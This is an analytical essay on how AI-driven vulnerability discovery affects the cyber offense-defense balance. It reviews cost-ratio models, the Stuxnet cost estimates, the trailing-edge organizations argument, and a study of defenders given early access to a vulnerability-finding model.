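This forecast applies only if other drones are the main defense. It is less directly relevant if defenders rely mostly on guns or area-denial weapons. It also covers only the defense of a target against a swarm, and drones have other military uses. In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, for example, Cogan and Panda argue that drones could help Taiwan resist an invasion by raising the attacker's losses and complicating its logistics, provided that Taiwan can buy them cheaply and keep producing them.

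### Better tools as higher spending

Garfinkel and Dafoe say that technology can affect a balance in three ways. It can create a new form of conflict, as computer networks did. It can change the success function for an existing form, so that two armies of the same size would fare differently with the weapons of 1910 than with those of 1850. Or it can increase A and D without changing the function, by making countries richer or by making weapons cheaper and more effective. Scholars had mostly neglected this third way, which was understandable while they were studying invasions, because technology can't increase the number of soldiers as easily as the number of copies of a program.

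Whether a better tool counts as more investment or as a new function depends on the units used to measure investment. Suppose a defender always spends $20,000 searching for the ten vulnerabilities, and both sides pay the same price per discovery. At $10,000 each, the defender finds two. An attacker that wants one zero day needs 1.25 discoveries, which cost $12,500, so Y/X is 0.625. If AI lowers the price to $4,000, the defender finds five, the attacker needs two discoveries, and Y/X falls to $8,000 divided by $20,000, or 0.4. At $2,500, Y/X rises back to 0.625. At $2,000, the defender finds all ten, and the attacker can't get a zero day at any budget.

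If investment is measured in discoveries, both sides have invested more and the function is the same as before. In dollars, the defender's investment never changed, so the change appears in the function instead. Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio is in dollars, so someone who used it without the model would see technology favor offense and then defense, and might look for two causes when the only cause was a steady fall in price.

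The example assumes that both sides get the cheaper tool at the same time. If attackers get it first, they gain in the meantime for a different reason, since their capability has grown and the defender's hasn't.

### How far the forecast depends on the model

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, argue that changes in quantity should be easier to forecast than new kinds of weapons. Armies learn to use and counter a new weapon partly by trial and error in war, which limits what anyone can foresee. Building more of an existing weapon may have more regular effects. Garfinkel and Dafoe borrow the distinction between qualitative and quantitative changes from Samuel Huntington's work on arms races and illustrate it with the dreadnought battleship. Its introduction was a qualitative change, and the race between Britain and Germany to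 build more was a quantitative one.

Automated vulnerability discovery seems to fit the quantitative case, but it may also change how often the attacker and defender find the same vulnerabilities. In the model, their discoveries are uncorrelated. Highly optimized tools might find the same vulnerabilities more often than people working in their own ways, and Garfinkel and Dafoe find that higher correlation favors the defender. In the extreme case, where both tools find the same vulnerabilities in the same order, the attacker must find one more than the defender to get a zero day. For defensive efforts of 2, 5 and 8, Y/X is then 1.5, 1.2 and 1.125, far above the values for independent searches.

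Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore call the short-run effect of automation ambiguous, because finding more vulnerabilities helps attackers while more overlap between discoveries plausibly helps defenders. They suggest collecting data on how much the discoveries of different tools overlap. Their essay for a wider audience leaves out the overlap and warns that the tools could at first benefit attackers most. The article's more cautious claim is better supported, since neither work estimates the size of the two effects.

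Garfinkel and Dafoe are more confident about the long run. If tools let defenders find a large majority of the vulnerabilities in their systems, faster than new ones appear, defense would seem to gain a decisive advantage. The security expert Bruce Schneier had similarly suggested that finding and patching every vulnerability in a piece of software would eventually be feasible. This outcome depends heavily on the rate at which new vulnerabilities appear, which the simple model sets at zero. If the number of vulnerabilities, N, grows in proportion to both sides' efforts, the defender always finds the same fraction of them, and the attacker's expected number of zero days keeps growing.

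Garfinkel and Dafoe report that OD-scaling survives several more realistic assumptions, including some correlation between discoveries, diminishing returns to effort and, in the invasion model, the arrival of reinforcements. Their general model still has only one round, in which both sides commit everything at once. They expected that adding rounds would not usually change the pattern, but had not explored this in depth. The single-round assumption matters for software because a defender that finds a vulnerability still has to fix it and get the fix installed, and an attacker can exploit the vulnerability in the meantime.

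## Applying the ratio to AI and cyberattacks

A cyberattack has many costs besides finding vulnerabilities. Two researchers estimated what each side spent on Stuxnet, the attack on Iran's Natanz plant, and disagreed about which side spent more.

### What Stuxnet cost

In *Offense-defense balance in cyberspace*, a master's thesis at the U.S. Naval Postgraduate School, Malone (2012) estimated that the attack cost $4.7 million. That would pay for ten people at government salaries for four years, their computers and one centrifuge for testing, plus 25 percent for secrecy. For the defense, Malone averaged three rough estimates of Iran's annual nuclear budget, which gave $440 million. He then assumed that Iran spent nearly 8 percent of it on protection, the same share as the U.S. National Nuclear Security Administration. This put the cost of defense at $34.3 million, about seven times the cost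 of the attack.

Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, came to the opposite conclusion. She estimates that the attackers likely spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions. She and Malone roughly agree on the cost of the defense, so they disagree almost entirely about the cost of the attack. In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, an International Security policy brief on the same research, Slayton explains that the great expense was intelligence. The attackers had to know how Iranian engineers controlled the pressure in their centrifuges, and learning this takes human spies because computers don't generally hold such details. Malone also mentions extensive reconnaissance, but his total has no separate item for it. Slayton's figure is therefore more plausible, though she offers it only as an order of magnitude.

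Malone's figure for the defense also depends on which costs count. He included physical security because Natanz was not connected to the internet. The American agency spent about a quarter of one percent of its budget on information security, and the same share of $440 million is $1.1 million. If only information security counts, the attack cost four times as much as the defense. Malone also compares four years of attacking with one year of defending. Four years of information security would have cost about $4.5 million, nearly the same as the attack. His data can therefore support an advantage for either side, or rough parity.

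### Why actual spending is not Y/X

Even exact figures for what both sides spent would not give the balance, because Y is the least the attacker needs to spend to reach its goal. If the goal was to damage some centrifuges, Stuxnet succeeded, so Y was at most what the attackers spent. If the goal was to stop enrichment, Stuxnet failed, since Slayton estimates that it set Iran's program back by less than three months, so Y was probably higher than what they spent.

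Malone's other case, the 2007 attacks that took Estonian government, bank and news sites offline, has a similar problem with the defender's spending. He estimates that the attackers spent $72,000 and the defenders $30.5 million, a ratio of 1 to 424. But the $30.5 million is a rough estimate of a year's security spending by the government, two banks and three news companies. They would have spent most of it even without the attacks, so we can infer little from the ratio about how much the attackers needed to spend.

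Lynn-Jones's training-center exercise, repeated with larger and larger attacking budgets, could in principle measure Y for a cyberattack. Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, a review of Slayton's article, suggests using wargames to gather data on the chances of success. He also thinks Stuxnet is probably an outlier. Slayton replies in her *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017) that she had asked an organizer of the National Security Agency's cyber defense exercise how many attempts a breach takes. The organizers did not count attempts because recording them would have distracted the participants, and they considered the exercise too artificial to provide good data. She doubts that anyone can usefully predict the minimum resources an attack needs, since every system is complex in its own way.

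AI removes part of this obstacle, because a model can repeat the same attack many times and the results are easy to record. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute ran Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, against a simulated corporate network. The model took over the network in three of ten attempts. But the network had no active defenders, so the test could not show what an attacker would need against a defender that spent its money well.

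Slayton also calls it misguided to assess costs alone. She defines the balance as the benefit of offense minus its cost, relative to the benefit of defense minus its cost. She estimates that each side valued Iran's nuclear program at around $10 billion a year. At that rate, a three-month delay would be worth $2.5 billion, well above an attack budget in the hundreds of millions. The attackers could have spent ten times as much as the defenders and still had good reason to attack.

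She is right that governments compare costs with benefits. Still, if Iran's program had suddenly become twice as valuable, attacking it would have been more tempting but no easier. It is clearer to leave the target's value out of the ratio, as Glaser and Kaufmann leave out the attacker's wealth, and then compare Y with what the attacker stands to gain.

### Organizations that don't invest

Forecasts that AI will eventually favor defenders usually assume that defenders will use it. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that many won't. They describe "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, have too few security staff and install updates slowly. In a British government survey they cite, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40 percent had adopted two-factor authentication.

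Such organizations have often escaped harm because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Murphy and Stone expect AI to remove this protection by making each additional attack cheaper. Suppose a firm spends $10,000 on security, an attacker would need $30,000 to break in, and the attacker would gain $20,000. The balance is 3, and the attack would lose money. If AI cuts the attacker's cost to $10,000 and the firm changes nothing, the attack becomes profitable.

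Under the optimality assumption, however, the balance might still be 3 if the firm could spend the same $10,000 on AI tools that would raise the attacker's cost back to $30,000. The firm is in danger because it hasn't done so. Murphy and Stone's argument therefore identifies a gap between the balance and actual security, but does not refute the ratio. They acknowledge that Garfinkel and Dafoe's model already implies that a defender who fails to respond will lose.

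Even a company with money can defend itself much less well than it could. Equifax, the American credit bureau, received a warning about a critical vulnerability in March 2017, when a patch was available, but it missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application in May, went unnoticed for 76 days and took records on about 148 million people. An audit years earlier had recommended automated patching and a complete inventory of the company's systems. Glaser and Kaufmann would count this as poor skill, which the ratio excludes, so even a very favorable balance would not have protected Equifax.

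A harder problem for the ratio is that one attacker can spread its costs over many victims. If a tool costs $1 million to develop and works against 1,000 firms, the attacker spends $1 million to rob one of them but only $1,000 per firm to rob them all. In his general estimates, Malone calculated that a low-budget defender spends $1.32 for each dollar a low-budget attacker spends. When he compared all American companies with all their attackers, the figure rose to about $130, mainly because he estimated that there were 5.7 million companies and only about 86,000 attackers. Analysts can still use the ratio in such cases if they specify how many targets the attacker is after.

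### Whether AI shifts the balance

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, doubts that a single balance for cyberspace is feasible or even desirable. People use the term "offense-defense balance" for costs, damage, coercive power and inconvenience. Even for costs alone, his earlier work found estimates for offensive operations that differed by six orders of magnitude. He thinks it is more useful to ask whether and how AI shifts the balance. He collected nine common arguments that cyberspace favors offense and nine that it favors defense, considered how AI might affect each, and concluded that the field is too varied for one answer.

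Lohn's doubt about a single number is a good reason not to average Stuxnet with an attack on a small business, but Glaser and Kaufmann never proposed such an average. It is also sensible to ask which way the balance is shifting, since errors that affect every estimate in the same way would partly cancel out. But the direction can also depend on the attacker's goal.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's search model, the same tools can shift the balance toward offense for one attacker and toward defense for another. Suppose better tools raise the defender's effort from two discoveries to seven, in a program with ten vulnerabilities. For an attacker that needs one zero day, Y/X falls from 0.625 to 0.48, a shift toward offense. For an attacker that needs four, Y/X starts at 2.5, but afterward no amount of attacker effort is enough, because the defender misses only three vulnerabilities.

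### A ratio of marginal effects

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, uses a different ratio. In his model, the probability of a breach, q, depends on how much AI the attacker has deployed, a, and how much the defender has deployed, d. His ratio R compares the effects of a little more of each:

R = (∂q/∂a) ÷ (−∂q/∂d)

If R is below 1, a little more defensive AI reduces the risk by more than a little more offensive AI increases it. Offensive AI strengthens attacks and helps attackers get around existing defenses. Bono calls the resulting loss of defensive effectiveness the adversarial discount. The more the defender has deployed, the more the attacker gains by getting around it.

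With the functional form Bono uses in his illustrations, and a signal strength of 1, R takes a simple form while the attacker has deployed almost no AI:

R = α/δ + (α + β) × d

Here α is the initial strength of offensive AI, δ is the initial strength of defensive AI, and β is how quickly offensive AI wears down the defense. If α is 0.5, δ is 1 and β is 0.25, R starts at 0.5, reaches 1 when d is two-thirds, and reaches 1.25 when d is 1. The defender therefore loses its initial advantage by investing.

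The investment still made the defender safer. If the probability of a breach started at 50 percent, raising d from 0 to 1 lowered it to 33 percent. But further defense now has less effect compared with further attack. Two-thirds of the rise in R in this example would have happened even if offensive AI did not wear down defenses, because each additional unit of defense makes a smaller proportional difference.

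OD-scaling concerns the total investment an attacker needs as both sides spend more, while R concerns the next unit of investment. In Bono's model, R keeps rising with d for any given a and never turns back in the defender's favor. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model has a reversal because the defender can eventually find every vulnerability, whereas Bono's defender has no fixed set to find. Both models could be right, since Bono's is better suited to detecting intruders, who can keep changing their methods, and Garfinkel and Dafoe's is better suited to searching a fixed program.

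R can't replace Y/X because Bono's a and d measure how intensively each side uses AI, not how many dollars it spends. If a unit of defense costs half as much as a unit of attack, a dollar of defense still does more than a dollar of attack when R is 1.25.

Bono's main result is about defenders with many systems to protect. If a company must divide its attention among ten equally important systems, R starts out ten times as high as it would for one system. That disadvantage disappears if warnings from each system are fully useful for protecting the others.

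### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organizations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, access to Mythos Preview for defensive work, but did not release the model to the public. Mosk used this program, Project Glasswing, to study what happens when defenders get a much better tool. He compared 13 participating organizations with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms excluded, for six months before and six months after the launch. He also compared them with 26 large non-Chinese firms, but only through May, because some of those firms may have gained access in June.

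Relative to the Chinese firms, the participants' disclosures of vulnerabilities rose by about 120 percent, or 36 more per firm each month. Disclosures of high-impact vulnerabilities rose about two and a half times. The rise was only about 40 percent relative to the other large firms, over a shorter period. Some of the difference may come from the choice of comparison group, but a large increase in discovery is hard to doubt. For the average participant, published vulnerabilities found by its own staff rose from about 4 a month to 32.

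The evidence about attacks is weaker. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of the participants' vulnerabilities within a month of disclosure. That share fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese firms. Relative to the other large firms, the fall in the one-month share was not statistically significant, but the share exploited within three months also fell by about two-thirds. Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established". The number of exploited vulnerabilities did not change.

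A share can fall this way even if the number of attacks doesn't. Suppose companies disclose 1,000 vulnerabilities and attackers exploit 14, or 1.4 percent. If the companies then disclose 2,200 and attackers still exploit 14, the share is 0.6 percent. Mosk thinks this kind of dilution explains the decline. Companies often learn of a zero day because someone is already using it, but nobody is using most of the vulnerabilities they find by searching their own code.

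The extra discoveries may still have been useful, even though the number didn't change. In the earlier example of a program with 10,000 vulnerabilities where each side finds 300, the attacker expects 291 zero days. If the defender's discoveries rise by 120 percent, to 660, and the attacker's stay at 300, the attacker still expects 280. If the program has only 1,000 vulnerabilities, the same change cuts the attacker's zero days from 210 to 102. Mosk notes that even a large proportional fall in zero days would be hard to detect within six months, so it is hard to tell from his data which case applies.

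Glasswing also doesn't test OD-scaling, because attackers did not have Mythos Preview. When only defenders increase their effort, a gain for them is consistent with Garfinkel and Dafoe's model at any level of investment. A test would require attackers and defenders to get comparable tools, and a measure of how much each side used them. Mosk has no data on attackers' spending, so his results can't give a value for Y.

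His data on outside researchers do bear on Garfinkel and Dafoe's question about how often different searchers find the same vulnerabilities. After the launch, researchers who had previously worked only on the participating companies' code reported 57 percent fewer vulnerabilities in it and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese companies' code. The participating companies may have been finding the same vulnerabilities first, which would suggest substantial overlap. But the researchers may also have switched to other code because they expected this to happen, and part of the decline may have begun before the launch.

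### How close defenders are to saturation

By June, the Glasswing participants' monthly disclosures were more than four times the 2025 average. If the participants had found nearly all the vulnerabilities in their software, and the software were not changing, new discoveries should have become rare. Anthropic reported that its partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in about a month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 additional disclosures a month.

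Finding a vulnerability protects nobody until someone fixes it. If a defender finds eight of ten vulnerabilities but repairs only two, an attacker that also finds eight will have, on average, 6.4 that still work, compared with 1.6 if the defender had repaired all eight. Mosk found no slowdown in repairs among disclosed vulnerabilities, but his data leave out those still waiting for a fix. Anthropic said its partners had not yet disclosed most of the 10,000 vulnerabilities they had found. Part of this backlog may be ordinary delay, because companies often get 90 days to prepare a fix before details become public. Still, Mosk suggests that fixing may become the main constraint.

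Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that the bottleneck is moving from finding vulnerabilities to checking reports, writing patches and releasing them. Their cost model adds up the cost of these stages and divides the total by the number of genuine vulnerabilities. Suppose AI produces 1,000 reports at $10 each, people check them at $200 each, 200 are genuine, and each of those costs $2,000 to fix and release. The average cost is $3,050 per fix, and it would still be $3,000 if AI made the reports free.

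Pesoli and colleagues report that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, using a system that tested for bugs, removed duplicates and tracked fixes. Volunteer maintainers of open-source software often lack comparable staff or funding. Defenders could therefore reach saturation in a few well-funded products long before they do in most software.

Another route is formal verification, in which someone writes a mathematical proof that a program cannot fail in a specified way, rather than looking for vulnerabilities one at a time, and a computer checks the proof. Murphy and Stone note that some people expect AI to make this possible for all software. They think this may be true for some well-equipped companies but does not match the reality at most. A proof can achieve what Garfinkel and Dafoe call defensive saturation for the specified kind of failure, even if nobody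 knows how many vulnerabilities the program started with.

A proof applies only to the properties and conditions it specifies. For example, a proof that a program can't crash with a memory error doesn't show that the program checks users' permissions correctly. Before Glasswing, memory errors made up about a third of the participants' disclosed vulnerabilities, so proofs that ruled them out everywhere would have left the other two-thirds. Attackers can also get in without exploiting software flaws. Pesoli and colleagues cite a 2025 Verizon report in which 20 percent of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability and 22 percent with abused login credentials. Y is the cost of the cheapest attack that works, so verified software raises Y only until another way in becomes cheaper.
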